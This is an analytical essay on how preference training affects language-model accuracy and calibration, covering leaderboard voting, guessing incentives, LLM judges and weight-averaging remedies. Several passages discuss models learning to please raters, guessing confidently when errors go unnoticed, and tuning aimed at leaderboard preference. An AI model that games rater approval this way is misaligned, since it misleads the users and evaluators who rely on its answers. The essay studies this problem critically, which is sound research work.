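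Other experiments suggest that models retain information about their own uncertainty. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), researchers rewarded a model for justified confidence and penalized it for confident mistakes. The model then stated low confidence in most of the answers it still got wrong. Analysis of its internal states indicated that the information about uncertainty was already there, and that training mainly improved how well the model stated it as a number.

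A model can keep usable information about its own uncertainty after preference training, but asking it for a percentage is not a reliable way to get that information.

Newer training stages don't automatically fix this. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a correct answer usually earns 1 and a wrong one 0, however confident the model is. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out that such a reward does not specifically discourage confident errors. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that reasoning models' stated confidence is too high and clusters around a few values, which gives later training little variation to learn from.

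### When ten answers agree

Many methods for detecting errors ask a model the same question several times and treat disagreement as a warning. One of them, semantic entropy, groups the answers by meaning and computes

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$. If ten answers split evenly between two meanings, $H$ is 0.69. If all ten agree, it is 0, whether they are right or wrong.

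*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) argues that preference training often makes methods that estimate uncertainty by comparing sampled answers useless, because the answers become too similar ("response homogenization"). The "alignment tax" in the title is this loss of information about uncertainty, not a loss of accuracy. On 40% of the 790 questions in TruthfulQA, all ten sampled answers fell into one group. Semantic entropy is always 0 on those questions, so its AUROC is necessarily 0.5. Token entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, reached 0.603, slightly better than chance.

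Liu got the 40% figure by comparing wording, putting two answers in the same group if they shared enough pairs of neighboring characters. Using embeddings, which are lists of numbers meant to represent meaning, raised the figure to 79%. But when Liu used models that check whether each answer logically implies the other, only 6% to 9% of a 200-question subset had a single group, compared with 28.5% by wording. Liu considers the logical test too strict, since two answers can agree on the main point and differ in detail. Still, the size of the effect is very uncertain, with results ranging from 6% to 79%.

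Other checks add to the doubt. Liu limited most answers to 40 tokens. On 50 questions, raising the limit to 200 tokens cut the share of questions whose answers all fell into a single group from 32% to 8%, although Liu gives 33.5% in the abstract for 200 questions at the longer limit. Liu also reports that this share rose from 28% to 55% as the overlap in wording required to group answers together rose from 0.3 to 0.5. A stricter requirement should split answers into more groups, so the share should have fallen.

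The comparison with base models is more convincing for one family than for the others. These are the shares of 200 questions on which all ten answers fell into one group by wording:

| Family | Base model | After SFT | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 1.0% | – | 28.5% |
| Zephyr (from Mistral-7B) | 0.0% | 1.5% | 4.0% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% |

Liu attributes the collapse to DPO because of the Zephyr results, but the increase after SFT is from three questions to eight. The average number of groups per question fell about as much during SFT as during DPO. In Tülu 3, which also had reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, that average rose again after SFT. Qwen3 has no public SFT version, so its much larger change could come from any part of its later training. Base models also vary their wording more, which this measure would count as disagreement even if the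 answers all meant the same thing.

Homogenization can't fully explain why disagreement worked badly on TruthfulQA either. With the logical test, the answers formed about five groups per question and rarely just one, yet semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.51. TruthfulQA's questions invite popular misconceptions, and a model may repeat a misconception as consistently as a fact. Consistency is also often desirable. In one of Liu's examples, all ten answers correctly said that swallowed watermelon seeds pass through the body harmlessly.

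### When guessing pays

A calibrated model can still state many falsehoods. If a base model has never seen someone's birthday, it might give each of 365 dates an equal chance. Its probabilities would be perfectly calibrated, but it would write the wrong date 364 times out of 365. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove a more general result under simplifying assumptions. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

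To say "I don't know", a model has to depart from the calibration it learned from text. Some loss of calibration is therefore desirable, but this doesn't justify GPT-4's loss, because the multiple-choice questions didn't offer "I don't know" as an option.

Kalai and colleagues argue that accuracy scores favor guessing over saying "I don't know". If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess can never lower the score. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, might give partial credit, but its grading rules suggest that a fair answer containing made-up facts could earn more. Developers choose training data and methods partly by such scores, so they may end up favoring models that guess.

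Deducting marks for errors changes the incentive. Suppose a wrong answer costs $L$ points and the model has a chance $p$ of being right. Answering earns $p - (1-p)L$ on average, which is more than the 0 for "I don't know" only if

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of $t$, the tester deducts $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. The deduction is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. The 2025 paper lists 2 points for 75%, but its own formula gives 3. On a four-option question, a deduction of one-third of a point is enough to ensure that blind guessing gains nothing on average.

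The same reasoning applies to preference training if people's judgments supply the reward. Suppose they spot a share $s$ of errors and treat the rest as correct answers. The break-even confidence becomes

$$p = 1 - \frac{1}{s\,(1+L)}.$$

If the model loses 3 points for each error people spot, answering scores better on average than saying "I don't know" only when its confidence is above a certain threshold. That threshold is 75% if people spot every error and 50% if they spot half. If they spot only a quarter, the model gains nothing by ever saying "I don't know". A severe penalty for errors therefore does little to discourage guessing when people rarely notice them.

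### Counting errors and non-answers separately

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions, and responses are graded as right, wrong or unanswered. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) used it to compare two of the company's small reasoning models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) and got somewhat different results. They also told the models to make their best guess if unsure.

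| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, question alone | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, question alone | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

On the question alone, o4-mini's accuracy is almost five points higher than GPT-5-mini's. With 1 point deducted for each error, GPT-5-mini scores −4.8 and o4-mini −56.2 per hundred questions. When both models had to guess, GPT-5-mini was more accurate, so its lower accuracy on the question alone wasn't due to knowing less. Its extra guesses were correct only about 9% of the time, so not answering had mostly been the better choice. The two models differ in too many ways to show what preference training did, but the comparison shows that accuracy can drop entirely because a model guesses less.

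Kalai and colleagues then tested a simple safeguard on four larger models. Each model answered twice, judged whether its two answers were consistent, and gave no answer if they weren't. Each entry below gives the percentage without this check, then with it. The last two columns are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 | 1 → 30 |
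| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 | 7 → 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 | 4 → 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 | 33 → 46 |

The check lowered accuracy in all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With 1 point deducted per error, the check raised every model's score, and GPT-5's rose from 5 to 28 points per hundred questions.

These results also count against a broad reading of Liu's argument. GPT-5's answers disagreed often enough for the check to remove 30 points of errors, though it also removed 7 points of right answers. Disagreement between samples can therefore still help identify errors in a heavily trained assistant, at least on obscure facts, where a model that lacks the answer may produce a different one each time.

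Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the prompt, so that a model can guess on an exam but decline to answer when errors are serious. The four models gave fewer answers as the stated penalty rose, but they still answered too often. Without the consistency check, all four had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9 points, and would have scored higher by never answering.

Some developers now report more than accuracy. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a "net score" that adds 1 for a right answer and subtracts 1 for a wrong one, according to Kalai and colleagues. That rule rewards any guess with a better than even chance of being right, which may suit trivia but not questions about an elevator's load limit. Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, reports calibration error beside accuracy. But a model that was always wrong and always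 stated 0% confidence would have no calibration error, so it can't replace a count of errors. A three-way count has no category for an answer such as "probably 1912, but check", which may be the most useful one a model can give.

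## Do people's preferences track correct answers?

Developers judge models both by tests with right answers and by how often people prefer the models' answers. A high preference rank is evidence of accuracy only to the extent that people prefer correct answers. Across many models, test scores and preference ranks usually rise together, because stronger models tend to be both more accurate and better liked. But a developer can raise a model's rank without making the model more accurate.

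### How votes become a ranking

Arena, a website that began as a research project at UC Berkeley and was previously called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, runs the best-known preference ranking. In 2026, it reported more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes. A visitor writes a prompt and receives answers from two unnamed models. As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains, the visitor can vote for either answer, call a tie or mark both as bad, and learns the models' names only afterward. There is no separate option for rating whether an answer is correct.

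A raw win rate would favor models that happened to face weak opponents. Arena's *FAQ* says that the site uses the Bradley–Terry system instead, which gives each model a strength $\beta$ and assumes that

$$\Pr(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(\beta_A - \beta_B).$$

This is the curve that reward models use, with one strength for each model instead of one reward for each answer. Software finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable.

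Arena's scores slightly understate the difference between two versions of the same model, which is the comparison needed to measure the effect of training. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) found that the scores imply odds too close to even, with log-odds about 9% too small. If the new version would beat the old one 60% of the time, the scores would imply about 59%. Collecting about 260 direct votes between the two versions avoids this bias and measures the win rate to within about 3 percentage points.

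### Adjusting for style

In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced a correction for the way answers look. LMSYS, the research group that then ran Chatbot Arena, added four features to the regression: an answer's length and its numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. The model becomes

$$\Pr(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big),$$

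where $z_k$ is a normalized version of $(f_A - f_B)/(f_A + f_B)$ for feature $f$, and $\gamma_k$ measures how much that feature sways votes. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative. Twenty extra tokens count for little between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but for a lot between answers of 20 and 40.

Length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit of $z$ is a standard deviation, an answer that much longer than its rival would win 56% of votes between equally strong models. Several models changed rank considerably:

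| Model | Rank on all prompts, before → after | Rank on hard prompts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

Even with style control, the ranking doesn't measure accuracy, because the correction doesn't discount votes for a confident false answer of ordinary length. It can also lower a model's score unfairly, since answers that explain their reasoning may be both longer and more often right. LMSYS acknowledged this problem and planned randomized trials to separate the two effects.

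Arena has since corrected for other influences on votes. Arena's *Sentiment Control* added controls for emoji and emotional tone. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, a new way of collecting votes in 2026 favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a regression term for each bias.

### Llama 4 Maverick

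On April 5, 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick. In its announcement, quoted in Willison (2025), the company cited an LMArena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version". That version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. But the downloadable model was a different version, and users soon noticed it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers of the one on the leaderboard.

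LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that the model's answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. In a statement also quoted by Willison, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customized models. It adds that Meta had labeled this one experimental but had not explained that the result didn't apply to the freely available model.

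LMArena then tested the released version, which ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, AiNews reported. At least part of the wide gap between the two versions came from tuning the experimental one for the kind of conversation voters like. The votes can't show which version was more accurate, because the experimental one might have given better answers as well as friendlier ones.

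### *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reported that Meta had tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. The researchers argued that testing many versions and publishing only the best score gives a company an unfair advantage, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually too high.

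To demonstrate this, they entered the same small model twice under different names. It scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two versions of a larger model, both candidates for release, scored 1059 and 1097. In simulations, they also found large gains from private testing, although they report a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another.

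LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulated gains depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much versions differ. It estimated the real gain from luck at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. It also pointed out that the two identical models' scores had overlapping confidence intervals, and that any company could test privately.

A rough calculation supports LMArena on the size of the effect. With 3,000 votes, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 0.9 percentage points, or about 6 Elo points. The best of 50 identical models would on average score about 14 points too high, or 2.25 standard errors. Luck alone therefore can't produce a 100-point gain with that many votes.

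Private testing can also affect a ranking in ways other than luck. LMArena says that any larger gain must come from "substantial model improvements", and that helping companies find their best models is good. Here "best" means most preferred. Choosing among 27 versions by their votes is a form of best-of-$n$ sampling, and Gao and colleagues' experiments showed that this can favor whatever errors the judge makes. Willison criticized an earlier reply from LMArena for ignoring the incentive to game the system. In September 2025, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site began marking the scores of privately tested models as "preliminary" until they had enough new votes after release.

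Singh and colleagues' training experiment bears more directly on accuracy. They gave copies of a 7-billion-parameter base model the same amount of supervised fine-tuning, but varied the share of the data that came from Arena. They then measured each copy's accuracy on MMLU and its win rate against Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Accuracy on MMLU |
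|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while accuracy fell slightly. LMArena objected that a language model had judged Arena-Hard, so the experiment doesn't show that human votes would have changed as much. That objection to the leaderboard claim is fair, but the experiment still shows that a model can improve greatly on a standard measure of preference without becoming more accurate on exam questions.

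### Votes and benchmark scores

Comparisons across models look more reassuring. Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, found that perceived quality in Arena's comparisons is strongly associated with benchmark performance, and that people's tastes differ mainly over style. *RSI Arena* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.73 between ten models' benchmark progress and their human ratings, and 0.72 after style control. But the length of a model's answers predicted its rating about as well, with a correlation of 0.78, and the longer answer won 72% of decisive votes. Ten models are too few to establish whether benchmark progress or answer length matters more.

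In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) analyzed 128,317 English-language votes on answers from 105 models. They had a language model, GLM 5.2, rate the accuracy of each answer from 0 to 10, then used a statistical model to estimate how much accuracy, style and other features each affected the votes. Accuracy mattered most, though its importance varied widely between users and depended on the prompt.

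This is the best evidence here that voters reward correct answers. Its weak point is the accuracy score, which also came from a language model. When a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, rated a sample, the two agreed on whether accuracy was low, medium or high for an estimated 81% of answers. Models' average accuracy scores had a correlation of 0.66 with their benchmark results, so the scores measure something related to ability. But a convincing error could mislead both the voters and the judge, and would look like evidence that people prefer accuracy.

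Even a perfect ranking of models by accuracy would be little help in predicting the accuracy of a particular answer. Only 9% of the variation in accuracy scores came from differences between models' averages, and the rest came from differences among answers from the same model.

Fradkin and colleagues also simulated a program that picks the answer each user would like best from ten models. They predicted that its choices would beat the answers of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most popular single model, 65% of the time. Yet the models it chose had an average benchmark score of 63, compared with 70 for Gemini. Pleasing individual users is therefore a different goal from choosing the model with the best test scores. The chosen answers weren't necessarily less accurate, because a weaker model can answer a particular question well.

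An overall ranking may also reflect the preferences of only a few of the people who voted. *SlopBench* (2026) cites a study by Garbacea and colleagues that ranked models separately for 115 Arena voters. The average correlation between a voter's own ranking and the overall one was 0.04 with the Bradley–Terry method and 0.43 with Elo scores. The large gap between these two standard methods suggests that one person's votes are too few to rank models reliably, so the 0.04 figure probably exaggerates how much voters disagree with the overall ranking.

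None of these correlations isolates the effect of preference training. A company's newest model is usually built on a stronger base model than its predecessor, which raises its test scores and wins it more votes. That produces a high correlation even if preference training wins votes but lowers accuracy.

### Lay voters and experts

Voters may generally prefer accurate answers and still miss errors that an expert would catch. Surge AI, which has a commercial interest in rival ways of evaluating models, describes a voter who chose an answer claiming that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan has slightly more than half the area. This example shows that such votes occur, but Surge AI would need to measure an error rate to support its broader claim that Arena's users don't check facts.

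*Search Arena* (2025) compared the votes of users on a similar site, for models that search the web, with the judgments of three expert annotators. On 100 sampled votes, leaving out ties, the experts agreed with the users 68% of the time. Chance would give 50%, so the users were not voting randomly. They may have been nearly as consistent as trained raters, since the InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. But the experts judged which answer was better, and the study did not treat the preferred answer as the correct one, so it doesn't show how often the users were misled by errors.

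The experiments by Wen and colleagues test this more directly, because they recorded both human verdicts and the correct answers. Even before RLHF, evaluators who were paid extra for correct judgments accepted 30% to 47% of wrong outputs. Arena's visitors have no such incentive, although they may know more about the questions they ask.

### Language models as judges

A language model that judges answers without a reference answer mostly predicts which ones people would like. In *RSI Arena*, the two benchmarks that correlated most with human ratings were WildBench (0.95) and Arena-Hard (0.85), which both use a language model to rate chat answers. GPQA, a science test with fixed answers, had a correlation of 0.77.

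Agreement can be much weaker. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) had a judge compare each model's answers with those of one fixed model, the anchor. The rankings had an average Kendall correlation of 0.48 with Arena's across different anchors, so, ignoring ties, the judge and the voters put about 74% of model pairs in the same order. Singh and colleagues cite a correlation of 98.6% between Arena-Hard and Arena's votes. The studies used different models and methods, so a judge that works well in one comparison may not in another.

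When people and language models disagree, the people aren't necessarily right. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,038 votes on pairs of reports in which models had analyzed users' own data. Users most often said they chose a report because it was "more complete". On 500 of the pairs, people chose the report with more figures 13.0% more often than three language-model judges did on average, and the one with more pages 11.3% more often. The judges more often chose reports whose models had made more calls to software tools, and their explanations emphasized validation and consistent numbers.

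The judges' reasons seem more closely related to accuracy, but more tool calls may mean either more careful checking or more failed attempts. The tasks had no answer key, so showing that the judges were better at recognizing correct analyses would require determining which analyses were correct.

### Expert comparisons and physicians' rubrics

OpenAI's GDPval tries to measure usefulness and correctness together. It contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a document from a set of files. Experts compared models' work with that of human professionals without knowing which was which (Axios, *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work*, 2025). On 220 tasks, they rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the professionals' 47.6% of the time. The figures were 38.8% for GPT-5 and 12.4% for GPT-4o, according to TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini,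 and Grok in real-world job tasks*. Arora's *GDPVAL* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9% by December 2025.

Experts are more likely than casual voters to notice a mistake, but they also consider structure and appearance. Claude had the highest overall score and did especially well on visual quality, although GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy and calculations. GPT-5 lost more often over formatting.

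The latest results on these tasks come from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which compares models with one another instead of with professionals. In its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest Elo rating, 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full at 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856. Each rating is uncertain by about 26 points, so the top three are effectively tied.

A rubric, or list of scoring criteria, can score accuracy separately from presentation. OpenAI's HealthBench has 5,000 health conversations and about 48,000 criteria written by physicians. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* lists five categories: accuracy, completeness, communication, understanding of context and following instructions. GPT-4.1 grades responses against the criteria, and its grades matched doctors' grades about as often as doctors' grades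 matched each other. Better communication can still offset a loss of accuracy in the total score, but the score on the accuracy criteria alone would show the loss.

The newer HealthBench Professional also penalizes long answers. Onyeije (2026) gives the penalty as 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, so a 4,000-character answer loses almost 6 points. Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) report that the best system, ChatGPT for Clinicians, outscored physicians who answered the same questions with unlimited time and web access. Wizwand's *Clinical Reasoning on HealthBench Professional (525 cases)* (2026) lists ChatGPT for Clinicians at 59, the GPT-5.4 model it is based on at 48.1, and a later system at 62.7.

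OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026) reported that a panel of physicians reviewed 3,500 answers and rated those of GPT-5.5 Instant above those written by other physicians on every criterion, including accuracy. This is much stronger evidence of accuracy than a public vote, because the raters were experts and judged accuracy separately. However, physicians' feedback had also shaped the model and OpenAI's other health tests. As with training on Arena data, a model may learn what its raters like as well as what is true.

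### Tests that are too easy

A test is saturated when the leading models score so close to the maximum that their scores barely distinguish them. GPT-4's base model reached 90% on AP Microeconomics and SAT Writing, and the largest Tülu 3 model passed 95% on GSM8K and HumanEval. Today's leading models are far stronger, so these tests are of little use for measuring small differences between them.

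HealthBench shows how an easy set of questions shrinks the differences between models' scores. On the full benchmark, OpenAI reported 32.0% for GPT-4o and 59.8% for o3, a gap of almost 28 points. On a subset of criteria that at least two physicians had validated, the scores were 88.7% and 92.8%, a gap of about 4 points.

The same thing happens to a loss from preference training. Suppose that training reduces the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.3 on every question in a test, and that the questions are equally difficult. The table shows how much accuracy would fall, and how many questions the test would need for the fall to reach two standard errors if the two runs are independent.

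| Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Loss (points) | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 42.6% | 7.4 | about 360 |
| 95% | 93.4% | 1.6 | about 1,600 |
| 99% | 98.7% | 0.3 | about 7,800 |

GSM8K has 1,319 test questions and HumanEval has only 164. A model that scores 95% on both could have this loss without a statistically clear drop on either. The drop would be clear on a test as long as GSM8K but hard enough that the model started at 50%.

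But harder tests are often small. The physics benchmark CritPt v2 has 70 challenges. For a model that solves half of them, the difference between two independent runs has a standard error of about 8 points, so even the 7.4-point loss in the table could be due to chance.

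## How far the loss can be avoided

Suppose that preference training raises a model's win rate from 50% to 65% and lowers its accuracy from 70% to 64%. This one result doesn't show whether a more helpful model has to be less accurate. To find out, researchers train or adjust the model in many ways and plot helpfulness against accuracy for every result. The invented results below add two more settings.

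| Setting | Win rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 50% | 70% |
| Half the training | 58% | 66% |
| Full training | 65% | 64% |
| Full training plus a remedy | 62% | 69% |

Half the training is worse than the remedy on both measures. The other three settings form the frontier, the set of points where a gain on one measure requires a loss on the other. In the original pair, a gain of 15 points in win rate came with a loss of 6 points in accuracy. The remedy keeps 12 points of that gain and loses only 1 point of accuracy. A new method that reached 66% and 71% would remove the trade-off, because it would beat all four settings on both measures.

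A frontier drawn this way includes only what people have tried, so it can prove that a loss was avoidable but not that it was unavoidable. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) estimates the highest reward a model can reach at each KL divergence from its base model, using only answers sampled from the base model. About 1,000 samples per prompt were enough for a stable estimate, while 10 or 100 gave estimates that were too low. This estimate is of reward, which may differ from accuracy.

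Researchers can get extra points on a frontier without more training runs by testing the model at several stages of each run. *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) tested six checkpoints each from SFT and DPO, and joined the best ones into a separate frontier for each method. Each frontier plotted the change in a value the training targeted against the side effects on other values.

### Averaging the weights from before and after RLHF

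Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) used such plots to compare many remedies for forgetting in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*. They first applied SFT to OpenLLaMA-3B, an open base model with 3 billion parameters. For preference training, they mainly used a simple form of RLHF. The model wrote 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model picked the best answer to each, and they trained the model on those answers. They repeated this for ten rounds and measured losses against the SFT model, so the results isolate the effect of preference training.

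As the reward rose, scores on reading comprehension and French-to-English translation kept falling. Scores on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell. The same training can therefore produce an alignment bonus early on and an alignment tax later.

The remedy that worked best was to average the model's parameters from before and after RLHF:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta.$$

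Here $\theta_0$ is the SFT model, $\theta$ is the model after RLHF, and $\alpha$ is the weight on $\theta$. If RLHF moved a parameter from 0.30 to 0.50, $\alpha = 0.25$ sets it to 0.35. Each value of $\alpha$ gives a new point on the plot without further training.

Lin and colleagues compared averaging with five other methods: stopping early, penalizing changes to the parameters, training only a small set of added parameters (LoRA), penalizing changes to the model's outputs, and keeping a running average of the parameters during training. All five reduced the losses but also lowered the reward. Averaging gave a better tradeoff between the two than nearly all of them.

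Averaging also mostly beat the two remedies OpenAI had tried on InstructGPT. With PPO, a stronger KL penalty prevented some of the forgetting but gave up much more reward than averaging did. Mixing in the original training text beat averaging on reading comprehension but not on common sense or translation. Even the largest mixture contained only about 1.6 billion tokens of that text, roughly 0.13% of the full 1.2 trillion, which may have been too little to preserve some skills.

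The effect of averaging depended on which layers it covered. Lin and colleagues divided the model's 26 layers into three groups and averaged one group at a time. Averaging only the layers nearest the input raised both the reward and the test scores. The researchers suggest that these layers represent basic features of words, which are useful for both conversation and tests.

They support this explanation with a simplified mathematical model. Two classifiers each use $n$ features, of which $n_o$ are the same, and each feature fails with probability $p$. If the two tasks have the same possible answers, averaging the classifiers changes accuracy from

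$$F_p\big((1-p)\sqrt{n}\big) \quad\text{to}\quad F_p\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{2}\,(1-p)\,n}{\sqrt{n+n_o}}\right),$$

where $F_p$ is an increasing function. If all the features are the same, $n_o = n$ and nothing changes. If none are, the quantity inside $F_p$ grows by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, because different features rarely fail together. For tasks with no answers in common, averaging changes nothing in this model. That is too optimistic for real language models, where averaging often lowers the reward.

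Lin and colleagues then divided the layers into three groups and gave each group its own ratio. They held the average ratio fixed and chose the three values that made high-reward answers from the RLHF model most probable. This worked better than plain averaging for every kind of preference training they tried. Using six or nine groups worked slightly less well than three, probably because the ratios began to fit the reward at the expense of other skills.

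They also applied the method to two public models trained with DPO. One was Zephyr-7B-β, based on Mistral-7B, and the other was based on Gemma-7B. The table gives each score before and after averaging.

| Measure | Zephyr-7B-β | Zephyr-7B-Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate (%) | 8.1 → 9.3 | 11.3 → 11.5 |
| Reading comprehension (F1) | 37.5 → 38.9 | 41.2 → 42.5 |
| Common sense (% correct) | 66.3 → 66.6 | 66.3 → 66.4 |
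| French to English (BLEU) | 36.6 → 37.2 | 38.1 → 38.7 |

All eight scores rose, so the DPO models were not on the frontier. But the gains are small, and the increases in win rate could be due to chance. The table leaves out the SFT models, so it doesn't show how far averaging reversed the original loss.

Lin and colleagues recommend setting $\alpha$ to 0.2 and report that this reduces forgetting without lowering the reward. By their formula, that setting keeps only a fifth of the change RLHF made, and it would be surprising if so little were enough for the full reward. The 0.2 may actually be the share of the earlier model, so anyone using the method would do well to test both readings.

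### Blends that beat both models

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, averaged base models from the Gemma-3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families with the finished assistants to recover calibration. The assistants were much more overconfident than the base models. On the science test GPQA, average confidence rose from around 40% to over 90%, with little change in accuracy.

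Many of the blends were more accurate than either parent on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. The table shows results for two Gemma-3 models. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum word count. The MATH column covers only the hardest problems.

| Model | Assistant's share | MMLU-Pro (%) | Calibration error on MMLU-Pro | IFEval (%) | MATH (%) |
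|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12B | 0 (base model) | 42.4 | 0.02 | 19.4 | 16.3 |
| 12B | 0.4 | 44.3 | 0.22 | 40.7 | 38.8 |
| 12B | 0.9 | 41.4 | 0.43 | 76.2 | 55.1 |
| 12B | 1 (assistant) | 39.8 | 0.53 | 77.1 | 55.8 |
| 27B | 0 (base model) | 49.4 | 0.04 | 20.3 | 24.9 |
| 27B | 0.5 | 51.9 | 0.22 | 51.9 | 52.6 |
| 27B | 0.9 | 49.8 | 0.34 | 77.6 | 63.1 |
| 27B | 1 (assistant) | 47.8 | 0.48 | 80.6 | 63.1 |

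On MMLU-Pro, the even blend of the 27-billion-parameter models scored 2.5 points higher than the base model and 4.1 points higher than the assistant, and its calibration error was less than half the assistant's. The benchmark has about 12,000 questions, so neither gap is likely to be due to chance. The best Qwen2.5-7B blend also beat both of the models it combined, scoring 45.8% while they scored between 43% and 44%.

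Hu and colleagues describe such blends as better than the assistant on both accuracy and calibration, which is true on MMLU-Pro. But the 27B blend with equal shares also lost 29 points on IFEval and 10 on MATH, so it would make a much worse assistant. A plot of only MMLU-Pro accuracy and calibration would not show these losses. The 27B blend with a 0.9 share is more practical, because it gained 2 points on MMLU-Pro and cut the calibration error by more than a quarter, while losing 3 points on IFEval and none on MATH.

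Even at a 0.9 share, the 12B model's safety score on a test of toxic language fell from 86.4 to 58.2. When Hu and colleagues went further in the assistant's direction, doubling the difference between the 12B base model and its assistant, the IFEval score fell to 10% and the MATH score to under 1%.

Rescaling the assistant's confidence is simpler than blending, but it requires a set of questions with known answers. Blending needs no such set and can also raise accuracy. *EpiCaR* (2026) uses blending as a benchmark for a method that teaches calibration during training.

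It is unclear why a blended model can outperform both of the models it combines. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training pushes the parameters into a narrow region that produces overconfident answers, and that blending moves them back toward a broader one, but they have no formal theory. Their comparison also includes all the training between the base model and the assistant, so preference training may account for only part of the loss.

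Averaging could help under each of the three views. It would restore some forgotten skills, undo some of the change in how the model answers, and weaken a learned habit of pleasing people. So if averaging works, that doesn't show which view is right. It also weakens useful changes as well as harmful ones.

### Changing what the training rewards

Developers also try to prevent the loss by changing the rewards. They add tasks with checkable answers, score correctness separately from style, or improve the judges. How well each method is likely to work depends on what causes the loss.

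| Method | If the model forgets | If it has the ability but doesn't use it | If it learns to please |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable answers alongside preferences | Keeps the tested skills in practice, but not others | Makes right answers it can already give more likely | Removes the reward for errors, but only on checkable tasks |
| Separate rewards for correctness and style | Helps little unless the tasks exercise the old skills | Keeps a preferred style from crowding out right answers | Stops style from making up for an error |
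| Better or assisted raters | Has no direct effect | Helps if raters notice the better answer | Reduces the errors that earn a reward |

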